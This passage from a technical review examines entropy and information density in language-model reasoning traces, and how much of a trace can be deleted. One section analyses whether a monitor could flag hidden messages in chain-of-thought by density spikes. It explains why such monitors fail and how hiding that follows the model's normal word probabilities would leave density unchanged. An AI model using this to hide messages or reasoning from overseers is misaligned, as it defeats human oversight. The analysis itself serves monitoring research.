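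There is no reason to treat 0.56 nats as typical of reasoning models in general. Related models not trained on traces had even lower averages on their own GSM8K solutions: 0.09 nats for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.26 for its instruction-tuned version. The average was higher for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22.9 million tokens of its traces and separated tokens in frequently repeated sequences from the rest. The remaining tokens, which made up 85 percent of the text, had an average entropy of 1.27 bits, or 0.88 nats.

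They also scored the same traces with a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its average entropy for those tokens was 1.98 bits, more than 50% higher than the writing model's own. The two models were uncertain in much the same places, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.84, but the second model was more uncertain overall. A monitor is usually a different model from the one that wrote the trace. If it used its own uncertainty to estimate how much choice the writing model had, it would overestimate that choice, even before converting the figure into a number of hidden bits.

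The gap between human and machine text also narrows when an outside model scores both. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a test with 200 samples in which GPT-2 scored general human and machine writing, not reasoning traces. The average perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average surprisal in nats, was 40.0 for the human text and 30.2 for the machine text, or roughly 3.7 and 3.4 nats per token. The spread within each group was larger than the difference between them. The order reversed with gzip, a standard file compression program, which shrank the machine text to 59 percent of its original size and the human text to 54 percent. Gzip looks for repeated strings of characters and has no knowledge of English, so the machine text was more redundant than the human text only when the measure drew on knowledge of the language.

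## Whether information is spread evenly through a trace

A minority of tokens carries most of the uncertainty in a reasoning trace. By contrast, according to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers choose wordings that spread surprisal as evenly as grammar allows, because listeners can process only a limited amount at once. If traces followed the same rule, a sudden dense stretch would be unusual, and a monitor might reasonably look for its cause.

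### Why an even spread should be easier to follow

Levy and Jaeger (2007), in *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*, gave two reasons to expect speakers to spread information evenly. The first treats speech as a noisy channel with limited capacity. A speaker who exceeds the capacity will be misheard and one who stays far below it wastes time, so the best policy is a steady rate just under the limit. The second is that if the effort of understanding a word grows faster than its surprisal, one very surprising word takes a listener more effort than several mildly surprising ones with the same total surprisal.

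Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, write the effort of processing $N$ words as

$$\text{Effort} \propto \sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n^k + cN$$

where $s_n$ is the surprisal of the $n$th word, $k$ is greater than 1, and $c$ is a fixed cost for each word.

Suppose two four-word sentences both carry 12 bits. In one, every word carries 3 bits. In the other, three words carry 1 bit each and the last carries 9. Raising each word's bits to the power $k = 2$ and adding the results gives 36 for the even sentence and 84 for the uneven one. Length adds the same $4c$ to both. Moving one bit from the 9-bit word to a 1-bit word would save 17 and add only 3, and similar moves keep lowering the sum until every word carries 3 bits. The even sentence's advantage shrinks as $k$ falls to 1. At $k = 1.25$ the sums are 15.8 and 18.6, and at $k = 1$ both are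 12.

The penalty on length keeps the speaker from adding words indefinitely. When $k = 2$, spreading 12 bits evenly over $N$ words gives a total penalty of $144/N + cN$. If $c$ is 9, the total is 72 for four words and 90 for either two or eight. A speaker who minimizes this total will therefore add words where the content is dense and drop them where it is predictable.

### The evidence from people

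Levy and Jaeger looked for this behaviour in English relative clauses where "that" is optional. A speaker can say "How big is the family you cook for?" or "How big is the family that you cook for?" Without "that", the word "you" both signals that a relative clause has begun and gives the clause's first word. If the signal carries 3 bits and the word another 2, "you" carries 5 bits. Saying "that" first moves most of the 3 bits onto a separate word.

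They took 3,452 such clauses from recordings of spontaneous American speech. To estimate how surprising each clause's first word would have been without "that", they deleted every optional "that" from the transcripts and calculated word probabilities from what remained. Speakers said "that" more often where the next word would otherwise have been surprising. In a further analysis, the clause's predictability still helped to explain the choice after Levy and Jaeger controlled for factors such as clause length and speech rate. *Uniform Information Density and Syntactic Reduction* (2025) lists similar findings, including one by Mahowald and colleagues that people are more likely to shorten "mathematics" to "math" where the context makes the word predictable.

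Both choices are phrasing freedom, since they don't change the meaning. If the hypothesis is right, the context partly determines them, so they leave less room for a hidden message than the number of alternatives suggests. The choice between using and omitting "that" has an entropy of 1 bit if both options are equally likely, but only 0.47 bits if the context makes one of them 90 percent likely.

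The evidence from readers is weaker. Meister and colleagues fitted the cost formula to reading times from four collections of English text and to people's judgments of whether sentences were acceptable. Values of $k$ slightly above 1 often fitted the reading times at least as well as $k = 1$, but they could never rule out $k = 1$, at which evenness makes no difference. Values above 1 fitted the acceptability judgments clearly better with every language model except the simplest. So people seem to find uneven sentences less acceptable, but it is uncertain whether they read even ones faster.

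### What counts as even

"Even" could mean that neighbouring words carry similar amounts of information, or that every word stays close to some average. A sentence whose words alternate between 3 and 5 bits is more even by the second definition than by the first, since each word is 1 bit from the sentence's average but 2 bits from its neighbours. *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order* (2023) notes that a local measure of unevenness is highest when surprising and unsurprising words alternate, and lowest when words appear in order of surprisal. When Meister and colleagues compared several definitions, distance from the average of the whole language predicted people's judgments better than differences between neighbouring words did.

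Juzek (2024), in *Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices*, argues that this vagueness is a serious problem for the hypothesis, and gives an example that goes badly for both definitions. Someone wrote "It is tough to score". Juzek constructed the alternative "To score is tough" and used GPT-3.5 to estimate the surprisal of each word:

| Sentence | Surprisal of each word, bits | Average jump | Average distance from the sentence's mean |
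|---|---|---|---|
| It is tough to score | 5.33, 1.93, 7.47, 0.30, 8.14 | 5.99 | 2.82 |
| To score is tough | 6.76, 9.48, 6.45, 9.72 | 3.01 | 1.50 |

The sentence that nobody wrote is more even on both measures. Juzek repeated the comparison for 936 pairs covering nine constructions. Choosing the sentence with smaller jumps in surprisal picked the real one 53 percent of the time on average, and choosing the one that stayed closer to its own mean did so 52 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common construction would have been right 55 percent of the time. Choosing the sentence with lower average surprisal was right 64 percent of the time, but Juzek points out that this test is nearly circular, because rare constructions have high surprisal because people seldom produce them.

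These results count against evenness as a general guide to how people build sentences, but less clearly against the cost formula, which Juzek did not test. The formula favours an even spread only between wordings with the same total information and the same length. "To score is tough" carries 32 bits, while the real sentence carries 23. With $k = 2$, the formula gives 272 for its words and 154 for those of the real sentence, so the real sentence has the lower cost unless the penalty for an extra word is more than 117. Two ways of saying something rarely carry the same total information, and a speaker who minimises effort may often accept some unevenness in return for a lower total.

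Longer texts are also uneven because they have structure. In *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024), Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues measured the surprisal of each token in 347 *Wall Street Journal* articles and 256 specialist texts in Spanish. Linguists had already divided each text into clause-sized units and arranged them in a tree that showed, for example, which clause elaborates on which. In both languages, a token's position in the tree helped predict its surprisal more than its position in the sentence and paragraph did. But position accounted for only a small part of the variation in surprisal.

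*The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up covering six languages, found that surprisal rises and falls in regular waves. The strongest waves were as long as a single clause-sized unit. The researchers think this refines the hypothesis, because neighbouring words can still carry similar amounts of information while the level drifts up and down. For a monitor, this means that peaks are normal in honest prose and that some recur at regular intervals.

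How dense a passage looks also depends on how much of the earlier text the reader has. *Uniform Information Density*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page, describes a study in which Genzel and Charniak estimated the surprisal of words in news articles using only their immediate context. Average surprisal rose from the start of an article to the end. A person reading the whole article might notice no such rise, because names and topics that look rare in isolation have already come up. Similarly, a monitor that scored the last page of a long trace without the earlier pages would probably overestimate the page's density.

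### Correct traces are smooth from step to step

Gwak, Son and Kim (2026), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, asked whether evenness separates traces that reach the right answer from traces that don't. They cut each trace into steps at its blank lines and defined the density of a step as the average entropy of its tokens:

$$ID_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{t=1}^{M_i} H_t$$

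Here $M_i$ is the number of tokens in step $i$ and $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$. They then rescaled the densities so that the lowest step in each trace scored 0 and the highest scored 1. Their global measure is the variance of these scores. Their local measure counts jumps, which are step-to-step changes more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change.

A trace can be smooth from step to step and still very uneven overall. For example, if eight steps have information densities of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average change between neighbouring steps is 1. Reordering them as 8, 1, 7, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4 raises that average to 4 but leaves the variance the same.

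The researchers tested three open reasoning models with seven or eight billion parameters, two of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Each model wrote five traces per question, and the researchers selected the trace that scored highest or lowest on each measure. The table gives the accuracy of the selected traces in percent, as an unweighted average over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | All traces | Fewest jumps | Most jumps | Highest variance | Lowest variance |
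|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 37.0 | 42.5 | 27.5 | 43.0 | 30.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 32.5 | 28.8 | 28.0 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0 | 55.3 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 52.3 |

Gwak and colleagues conclude that good reasoning combines local evenness with global unevenness. Their results support local evenness for all three models. In mathematics, the evidence for global unevenness comes almost entirely from one model, since high- and low-variance traces did about equally well for the other two. The evidence was stronger outside mathematics. The researchers tested the two R1-Distill models on graduate-level science questions and two sets of questions from the American law school admission test, and high-variance traces beat low-variance ones in all six comparisons, by 3 to 16 points.

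Different versions of the work give the two findings different weight. A shorter version, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), covered one model and three benchmarks. It presented global unevenness as the main result and reported that local evenness had mixed effects.

Juzek's complaint about definitions applies here too, because the results depend on what counts as a step. When the researchers cut traces at words such as "But" and "Wait", the traces with fewer jumps still did better in seven of nine comparisons. Those with high variance did better in four, worse in three and equally well in two. When they used fixed blocks of 2,048 tokens instead, traces with high variance did better in eight of nine comparisons, while selecting for the most or the fewest jumps gave identical accuracy every time.

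The identical scores probably come from how the jump measure is calculated. Among $n$ changes, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the average, so a trace needs at least 11 changes before any can count as a jump. With blocks of 2,048 tokens, that takes more than 22,000 tokens. The jump count also isn't adjusted for length. A trace with more steps has more chances to jump, so choosing the trace with the fewest jumps may partly mean choosing a short one.

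### Why correct traces are uneven overall

On the 2025 AIME, the average density of correct traces fluctuated at first, stabilized in the middle of the trace, and then declined towards zero, as one would expect if the model tried several approaches, committed to one and worked out the answer. A gradual decline produces high variance with few jumps. The incorrect traces stayed roughly flat and noisy, with occasional spikes, as if the model had never settled the question.

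Gwak and colleagues suggest that traces differ from speech because a speaker paces information to help a listener, while a model writing a trace has no listener and is just working on a problem. To test this, they prompted two of the models to explain their reasoning to a listener. The number of jumps fell by 29 percent for Qwen3-8B and 18 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

But if pacing for a listener makes information more even overall, the variance should have fallen too. Instead it rose by about 6 and 11 percent, which counts against the explanation. Both changes also made the traces look more like correct ones, yet accuracy dropped from 67 to 63 percent and from 41 to 37 percent. Each drop amounts to little more than one question on a 30-question test. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that a smoother trace with a more uneven profile helps a model reason. The profile looks more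 like a result of reasoning well than a cause of it.

Some of the peaks come from places where a model expresses doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, treat sentences such as "Wait, is that correct?" as a source of information in their own right. They measure the information in a step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the final answer $Y$:

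$$\Delta_t = H(Y \mid s_{t-1}) - H(Y \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the question plus everything the model has written up to that point. This is a different quantity from surprisal. An unexpected turn of phrase may have high surprisal and no bearing on the answer, while a completely predictable line of arithmetic may settle it.

The researchers argue that a model's internal doubt has no effect until the model writes it down, because later tokens depend only on the text so far. That seems too strong, since language models of this kind can reuse internal results from earlier positions, so unwritten doubt could still affect later tokens. The paper also includes a proof that occasional expressions of doubt eventually bring the model's uncertainty about the answer to zero, but the proof assumes that each one reduces that uncertainty by some minimum amount, and a model with no uncertainty can still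 be wrong.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Kim and colleagues took failed attempts by two models without reasoning training, cut them off partway, and inserted a short expression of doubt that didn't identify the error. About 15 percent of the attempts then reached the right answer. When the cut came 90 percent of the way through, models that continued without the insertion almost never reached the right answer.

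Models performed worse when they were discouraged from expressing doubt. Blocking nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "actually", lowered the performance of two larger reasoning models by around 10 percent, even though the models sometimes found other ways to express uncertainty. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800 of its own correct traces, written under an instruction not to express doubt. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 80 to 43 percent.

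When reasoning models questioned a step without any visible error, the reasoning was correct about three times out of four, so much of this doubt was unnecessary. The word "wait" also tends to be improbable where it appears, even in models that readily learn to use it. Ordinary traces therefore contain many small bursts of surprisal that come from checking, and a reader looking for something odd would find plenty of them, though many have no effect on the answer.

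### Could a dense stretch signal hidden content?

The main problem with a monitor that raises an alarm whenever part of a trace is unusually dense is that many innocent traces have dense parts too. Suppose one trace in 1,000 contains a hidden message, and the alarm catches 90 percent of those but also goes off for 10 percent of ordinary traces. (These numbers are invented, and probably generous.) In 100,000 traces, it would catch 90 messages and raise 9,990 false alarms. Exploration, doubt and the structure of the argument all produce peaks in density, so it would be hard to achieve a low rate of false alarms without missing most messages.

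A hidden message also doesn't have to make the text denser. If "So" and "Right" each have a 50 percent chance of coming next, either one carries 1 bit of surprisal, whether the model picked it at random or to encode something. Density rises only when hiding a message makes the model use unlikely words more often than it normally would. If one word has a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, the average surprisal is normally 0.47 bits. Using the two words equally often would raise it to 1.74 bits. The alarm would therefore work best against hiding that ignores the model's usual word probabilities.

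Gwak and colleagues designed their measures to identify good reasoning, and the measures are poorly suited to detecting hidden content. Their density is an average of entropies, so an odd choice of word would affect it only indirectly, by changing what the model expects afterwards. A monitor would do better to use surprisal, which measures how unexpected the chosen word is.

Their global measure can make a trace with a spike look less suspicious than an ordinary correct one. If 99 steps of a 100-step trace have the same density and one is far denser, the dense step scores 1 after rescaling and the others score 0, which gives a variance of about 0.01. A trace that declines steadily from 1 to 0, as an ordinary correct one might, has a variance of 0.085. The jump count would include the spike, but it would also include the spikes in ordinary wrong answers.

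Encoded reasoning would probably score as extremely dense when measured with a different model that had never learned the notation, but a monitor would hardly need a density measure to notice that the text is unreadable.

Neither Gwak and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested any of this. Their experiments concern whether answers are correct, and none of the traces were known to contain hidden content. A direct test would have one model solve the same problems with and without a planted message, then check whether the density profiles differ more than they do between two ordinary attempts. Comparing attempts at the same problem would remove much of the natural variation, such as the difference between an easy question and one that needs a long search. A monitor in normal use could make a similar comparison by sampling several more traces from the model for the same problem, but only if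 there were good reason to believe that those traces contained nothing hidden.

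## How much of a trace can be deleted

Entropy and density describe how predictable a trace is, but they can't show whether the model needs it. To find out, researchers delete parts of a trace and check whether the model still reaches the right answer. The basic experiment goes like this:

1. A model solves a problem in the usual way, and the researchers save its trace.
2. They divide the trace into units, such as tokens, sentences or paragraphs, and rank the units by some rule.
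3. They delete the lowest-ranked units until only a chosen share of the trace is left.
4. They give the model the problem again with the shortened trace, marked as finished reasoning. They often add words such as "Therefore, the answer is" so that the model has to answer at once.
5. They compare its accuracy over many problems with its accuracy when it gets the whole trace back.

In the trace about packs of pens, this would show whether the model really can do without the sentence that begins with "Wait".

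In the last step, the fair baseline is the answer the model gives when the full trace is fed back in the same way as the shortened one, not its original answer. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), a study of programming tasks, points out that writing a new answer can change whether it is correct even if nothing is missing from the trace. Against the full-trace baseline in the study, removing about half of each trace caused no statistically significant change in accuracy on two programming benchmarks.

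### Deleting the most predictable steps

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, tested the natural idea that a model can do without the steps it was most certain about. They divided traces at blank lines and defined the entropy of a step as the sum of the entropies at its tokens:

$$H(S_i \mid S_{<i}) = \sum_{j=1}^{M_i} H(t_{i,j} \mid c_{i,j})$$

Here $S_i$ is the $i$th step, $M_i$ is its number of tokens, $t_{i,j}$ is its $j$th token, and $c_{i,j}$ is everything before that token. They also proposed dividing the sum by $M_i$ so that long steps don't score high just for being long.

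An inequality motivates the method:

$$I(S_i; A \mid \text{all other steps}) \le H(S_i \mid S_{<i})$$

The left side is the information that a step adds about the answer $A$ for someone who already has the rest of the trace. If the step was nearly certain in advance, it can add almost nothing. This assumes an ideal reader, who could restore any predictable step, like the twin in Shannon's guessing game. But a model that has to answer at once cannot write the step out again, so it may need the step even if it could have predicted every token.

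In their main test, Li and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 50 mathematics problems and replaced each deleted step with a marker. When they deleted the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy stayed at 74 percent until 80 percent of the steps were gone. Those steps contained only about 40 percent of the tokens, so the remaining steps were on average six times as long as the deleted ones. When they deleted steps at random, accuracy began to fall after 40 percent were gone, and when they deleted the highest-entropy steps first, it fell immediately.

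Deleting steps by entropy looks clearly better than deleting them at random only when the comparison counts steps rather than tokens. Measured in tokens, accuracy began to fall at about the same point under both rules. Deleting 80 percent of steps by entropy removes about 40 percent of the tokens, the same amount as deleting 40 percent of steps at random.

Li and colleagues then applied the 80 percent rule to other models and benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after deletion, with the share of tokens removed in brackets.

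| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 7B | 88.2 → 88.2 (30%) | 63.3 → 56.7 (36%) | 35.7 → 35.7 (37%) |
| R1-Distill, 14B | 84.4 → 82.2 (31%) | 65.5 → 58.6 (44%) | 58.6 → 51.7 (40%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 → 91.1 (27%) | 79.3 → 81.5 (45%) | 76.9 → 76.0 (41%) |
| QwQ-32B | 92.4 → 91.8 (33%) | 79.1 → 74.1 (55%) | 66.7 → 65.5 (43%) |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a drop of seven points is two problems and may be chance. The most reliable figures come from two collections totaling about 130,000 problems, where the 7B model's accuracy fell from 63.7 to 62.2 percent on one and from 48.4 to 47.3 percent on the other. Deleting this much of a trace therefore lowers accuracy slightly.

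How small it looks depends on what the model can do with no trace at all. QwQ-32B solved 94.1 percent of GSM8K with its full trace and 93.9 percent without any, so on those problems essentially the whole trace is deletable, which says more about the problems than about the trace. On the 2024 AIME the trace was worth 17 points, and deleting 80 percent of steps lost 5 of them, or about 30 percent of the benefit. (A score of 62 percent on the AIME without a trace suggests that the model was still reasoning inside its answer. If so, it may have been able to rework some deleted steps there too.)

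### Random deletion does as well

In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (2026) gave every selection rule the same number of tokens to keep. They tested six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions, and allowed at most 64 tokens for the answer. They reported accuracy as a percentage of the model's accuracy with the full trace, so a model that fell from 80 to 60 percent correct would score 75 percent.

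With gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, deleting half or more of the trace gave these results:

| Sentences kept | Share of full-trace accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 78–90% |
| Lowest entropy | 40–79% |
| Highest entropy | 60–89% |

The rule of keeping the highest-entropy sentences corresponds to Li and colleagues' method. Averaged over all levels of deletion, it scored 1 to 8 points below random selection for all six models on all three years of the AIME tested. On the other tasks, the rules were often nearly tied. Across all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, neither entropy rule beat random selection by more than 3 points.

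The two studies used different methods, and their findings only partly conflict. Candussio and colleagues tested no DeepSeek models, ranked sentences rather than paragraphs, and discarded any trace that didn't finish within 16,384 tokens, which probably excluded some of the hardest problems. They too found that models can still answer correctly after much of the text is deleted, but their results undercut the claim that low entropy identifies which text to delete.

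Repetition could explain why deleting sentences at random works so well. Suppose a trace states a crucial result five times. If each sentence has a 50 percent chance of being deleted, at least one copy survives 97 percent of the time. Any one copy can be deleted safely, but the model would fail if all five were deleted, so whether a sentence is deletable depends on what else remains in the trace.

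### Why numbers confuse the token-level results

Results are less consistent for deleting single tokens. Li and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply once they removed 20 percent of tokens, starting with the lowest-entropy ones, and concluded that whole steps are the right unit to delete. Candussio and colleagues found that *keeping* the lowest-entropy tokens worked much better than keeping random ones for the Qwen3 models, but only in mathematics. The advantage was negligible or reversed for the gpt-oss models.

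Candussio and colleagues suspected that this result was due to numbers, rather than to predictable tokens in general carrying the reasoning. Digits tend to have low entropy because there are only ten candidates when the context calls for one, and they carry much of the content in a mathematics problem. A rule that keeps low-entropy tokens will therefore keep many numbers, even though it doesn't select for them.

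To separate the two properties, the researchers added a rule that kept only numbers and another that kept low-entropy tokens other than numbers. Both did much worse than keeping all low-entropy tokens, so numbers alone don't explain the advantage. One example asked for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). With a tenth of the tokens kept, the low-entropy selection was a jumble of digits and symbols, but gpt-oss-20b still answered 27. Given only numbers, it answered 729, even though the digits 27 appeared in the text several times. It also answered 729 when given the low-entropy tokens without numbers, which left scraps such as "cube as consecutive".

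The numbers may have been unimportant, or the model may have been unable to interpret bare digits. The text alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Restoring the model's internal states

A language model represents each token as lists of numbers called activations, which it computes in a series of layers. At each layer, a token's activations can depend on those of earlier tokens. The activations at the last "36" in the pens trace can therefore reflect that 36 is the number of pens in three packs and that the school needs 40.

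Candussio and colleagues ran each model over its complete trace and saved the activations. They then gave the model the shortened trace and replaced the activations at every surviving token with the saved ones. The model received the same words as before, but its activations at those words now came from reading the whole trace.

The table shows the share of tokens a model had to keep to retain 90 percent of its full-trace accuracy on the 2025 AIME, averaged over the six models.

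| Tokens kept | Ordinary deletion | Original activations restored |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | never reached 90% | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, no numbers | never reached 90% | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

This supports the explanation based on numbers. When tokens kept their original activations, numbers alone outperformed the low-entropy selection, which lost its advantage when the researchers excluded numbers. For most models, keeping 10 to 20 percent of the tokens in this way nearly restored full performance. On the science questions, where numbers matter less, no selection rule did significantly better than chance.

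The same surviving words can thus be nearly useless or nearly sufficient, depending on the internal states that go with them. Much of what the model uses when it answers is held in those states and can't be read off the remaining words. This doesn't show that the other 91 percent of the trace was redundant, because the model had processed that text when it computed the saved activations, so the deleted words had already affected those activations.

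The experiment also doesn't reveal secret content, because anyone with the model and the full trace could compute the same activations. Some of the surviving numbers may have been the final answer, so part of the recovery may come from copying that answer rather than from preserved reasoning.

*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens store the state of a computation, and that their meaning to a human reader can be incidental to that function. The results with restored activations fit the first claim. They support the second less, because the most useful tokens in mathematics were numbers, while line breaks and sentence endings helped little even with their original activations.

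### Copying the answer from the trace

Traces usually state their answer before they end, often several times. A model given back most of its trace may therefore be able to copy the answer without following the reasoning.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, identified this problem in experiments that insert errors into worked solutions instead of deleting text. Errors throughout the last third of a solution lowered a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by 76 points. When Garcia removed the line that stated the final answer and repeated the test, accuracy fell by only 4 points, so the original test had mostly shown where the answer was rather than which reasoning mattered. Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong final answer. Several models of around seven billion parameters almost never recovered the right answer, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed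 the wrong one only about 1 percent of the time.

Papamichalis and Ruane tested how much copying affects deletion experiments. They had two models of about 1.5 billion parameters write traces, then removed the formatted final answer, as such experiments commonly do. The end of the trace often still contained the correct answer, and keeping the end initially seemed to be the best policy. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-1.5B scored 75.5 percent with the whole trace, 75.1 percent with only the last half and 70.6 percent with only the last quarter. That last quarter contained the correct answer in 79 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for the first quarter.

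So they deleted every restatement of the correct answer, along with the final sentence, and ran the tests again. With only the rest of the trace, accuracy fell from 75.5 to 41.2 percent for R1-Distill-1.5B on GSM8K, from 34.2 to 19.9 percent for the same model on MATH-500, and from 68.8 to 49.5 percent for an instruction-tuned Qwen model on GSM8K. By this measure, between a quarter and a half of the accuracy had come from restated answers.

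That estimate could be too high or too low. Deleting "So the school needs 4 packs" removes the last piece of reasoning as well as the answer, which makes copying look more important than it is. A paraphrase of the answer, such as "one more than three", would not be deleted, which would make copying look less important than it is.

Removing the answers also changed which parts of the trace seemed worth keeping. These are R1-Distill-1.5B's scores on GSM8K when it kept half the tokens:

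| Half of the trace kept | Accuracy with answers left in | Accuracy with answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| The last half | 75.1% | 39.1% |
| One block from a random place | 61.6% | 40.5% |
| The first half | 40.8% | 34.4% |
| Most surprising content tokens | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Tokens that received most attention | 25.3% | 16.5% |
| Scattered tokens chosen at random | 38.7% | 12.4% |
| Most surprising tokens of any kind | 20.2% | 8.3% |

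"Content" here means anything not on the list of connectives and formatting that Papamichalis and Ruane used to decompose entropy. After they removed the answers, keeping the highest-scoring tokens never beat keeping a continuous block from a random place, for any scoring method or any combination of model, benchmark and amount kept. A block is readable, while the highest-scoring tokens are fragments from all over the trace, so these comparisons probably measure whether the model can read what is left more than whether the scores identify important tokens.

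The end of a trace sometimes held useful text besides the answer. With the answers removed, the last half of the instruction-tuned Qwen model's trace still scored 48.5 percent, twice as much as a random block. For R1-Distill-1.5B, a random half of the trace without answers did almost as well as the entire trace without answers. Much of the text could therefore still be deleted, but removing the answers had already made the trace much less useful.

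Papamichalis and Ruane note that none of the compression studies they cite, including those by Li and colleagues and by Candussio and colleagues, removes restated answers. Randomly selecting whole sentences from a long trace would often keep at least one copy of the answer, which may be part of why random selection does so well. How much this inflates the results for larger models is unknown. Garcia found that larger models are better at rejecting a wrong answer, but they could still copy a correct one from the trace.

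Experiments that train a model on shortened traces provide better evidence for token scores. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) repeatedly deleted the token whose removal least reduced the probability of the remaining trace and the answer, recalculating after each deletion. Weaker models trained on the resulting traces did better than those trained on traces shortened at random, by surprisal, or by a scoring method based on GPT-4's judgments. The procedure tended to delete equations and mathematical symbols last.

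Copying can't explain this advantage, because the students had to write their own traces when tested. A token can be a useful example for a student but of little help to a model that reads it out of context. The choice of unit also matters. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that three scoring rules worked about equally well for deleting whole steps from training traces, but two of them, both based on the model's probabilities, failed badly for deleting tokens.

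### Deletable afterwards or never needed

Text that can be deleted from a finished trace may still have been necessary to produce the rest of it. In the pens example, the model could answer correctly from "So the school needs 4 packs" alone, but it may have found the 4 only by first writing that three packs give 36. Deleting that calculation afterwards tests only whether the model can answer without it once the 4 has been written down.

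Cutting a trace short is a closer test of how much can be deleted, because everything before the cut is intact and the model never sees what came later. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped traces after each sentence and forced an answer. The model's confidence in its answer usually rose abruptly, and they called the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. The answer at that point generally matched the model's final answer, and later sentences hardly affected it. On average, the boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens in a Gemma 4 model's traces, depending on the benchmark, and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b's.

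These figures cover only problems where the trace made a substantial difference, since the researchers excluded those the model could solve without one. They measure when the model's answer stopped changing, whether or not it was right. Text after the boundary could still affect the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered half the numbers after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces, the answer changed in 28 percent of cases. When they altered half the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, it changed in 73 percent.

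The boundary is also much easier to find in hindsight. *CALM* (2026) tested a rule that a model could apply while writing, stopping as soon as successive trial answers agree. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 46.0 percent on a set of olympiad problems with this rule and 56.4 percent when it continued to the end, so some answers that looked settled were not. If a check catches an error one time in ten, the other nine checks will look wasted afterwards, but the model can't predict which one it will need.

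Modest cuts seem safer. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), dropping the last segment of each trace saved 26.8 percent of tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 92.6 percent. Cutting 67.4 percent of tokens from the end lowered accuracy by 8.6 percent. Scalena and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise the boundary from a model's activations, and stopped traces there with little loss of accuracy. The typical saving on MATH-500 ranged from 35 percent for gpt-oss-20b to 55 percent for the Gemma model.

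### Training models to write less

The most direct way to show that text need never have been written is to train a model to leave it out and then test the model on new problems. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, did this with reinforcement learning. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a correct one earned

$$R = \left(1 - \frac{1}{T\ln K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{u \ge t} H_u\right) e^{-\lambda (L-\mu)/\sigma}$$

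The part in brackets rewards traces whose entropy falls early and stays low. $H_t$ is the average entropy of the $t$th chunk of text, $T$ is the number of chunks, and $K$ is 20, the number of candidate tokens used to estimate entropy. The formula replaces each chunk's entropy with the highest entropy from that chunk to the end. If four chunks have entropies of 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, they count as 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The second value increases because the model's uncertainty rose again in the third chunk. The average is 0.475, and the part in brackets equals 0.84.

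The other factor is larger for shorter traces. It depends on how many standard deviations $\sigma$ a trace's length $L$ is from the average length $\mu$ of several attempts at the same problem. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a trace one standard deviation shorter than average gets about 5 percent more reward.

Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and one of graduate-level science, the trained models wrote less and scored higher:

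| Model | Accuracy before → after | Average tokens before → after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.5% → 50.8% | 11,100 → 7,500 | 32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.1% → 72.2% | 8,500 → 4,500 | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% → 78.1% | 8,900 → 4,200 | 53% |

This training evidently taught Qwen3-8B more than to stop early. Before training, when a prompt made the model skip the reasoning phase, its responses averaged 4,100 tokens, almost the same as after training, but its accuracy was only 55.2 percent.

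The rise in accuracy doesn't show that the extra reasoning was harmful. Wei and colleagues found that 27.6 percent of the smallest model's earlier failures became successes after training. In almost all of these, the original model had reached the 16,384-token limit without answering, and it might have solved some of them with a higher limit. Of the problems the original model had solved, 7.8 percent became failures. On problems solved both before and after training, the average length fell by 34 percent, which is a better estimate of how much unnecessary text the training removed.

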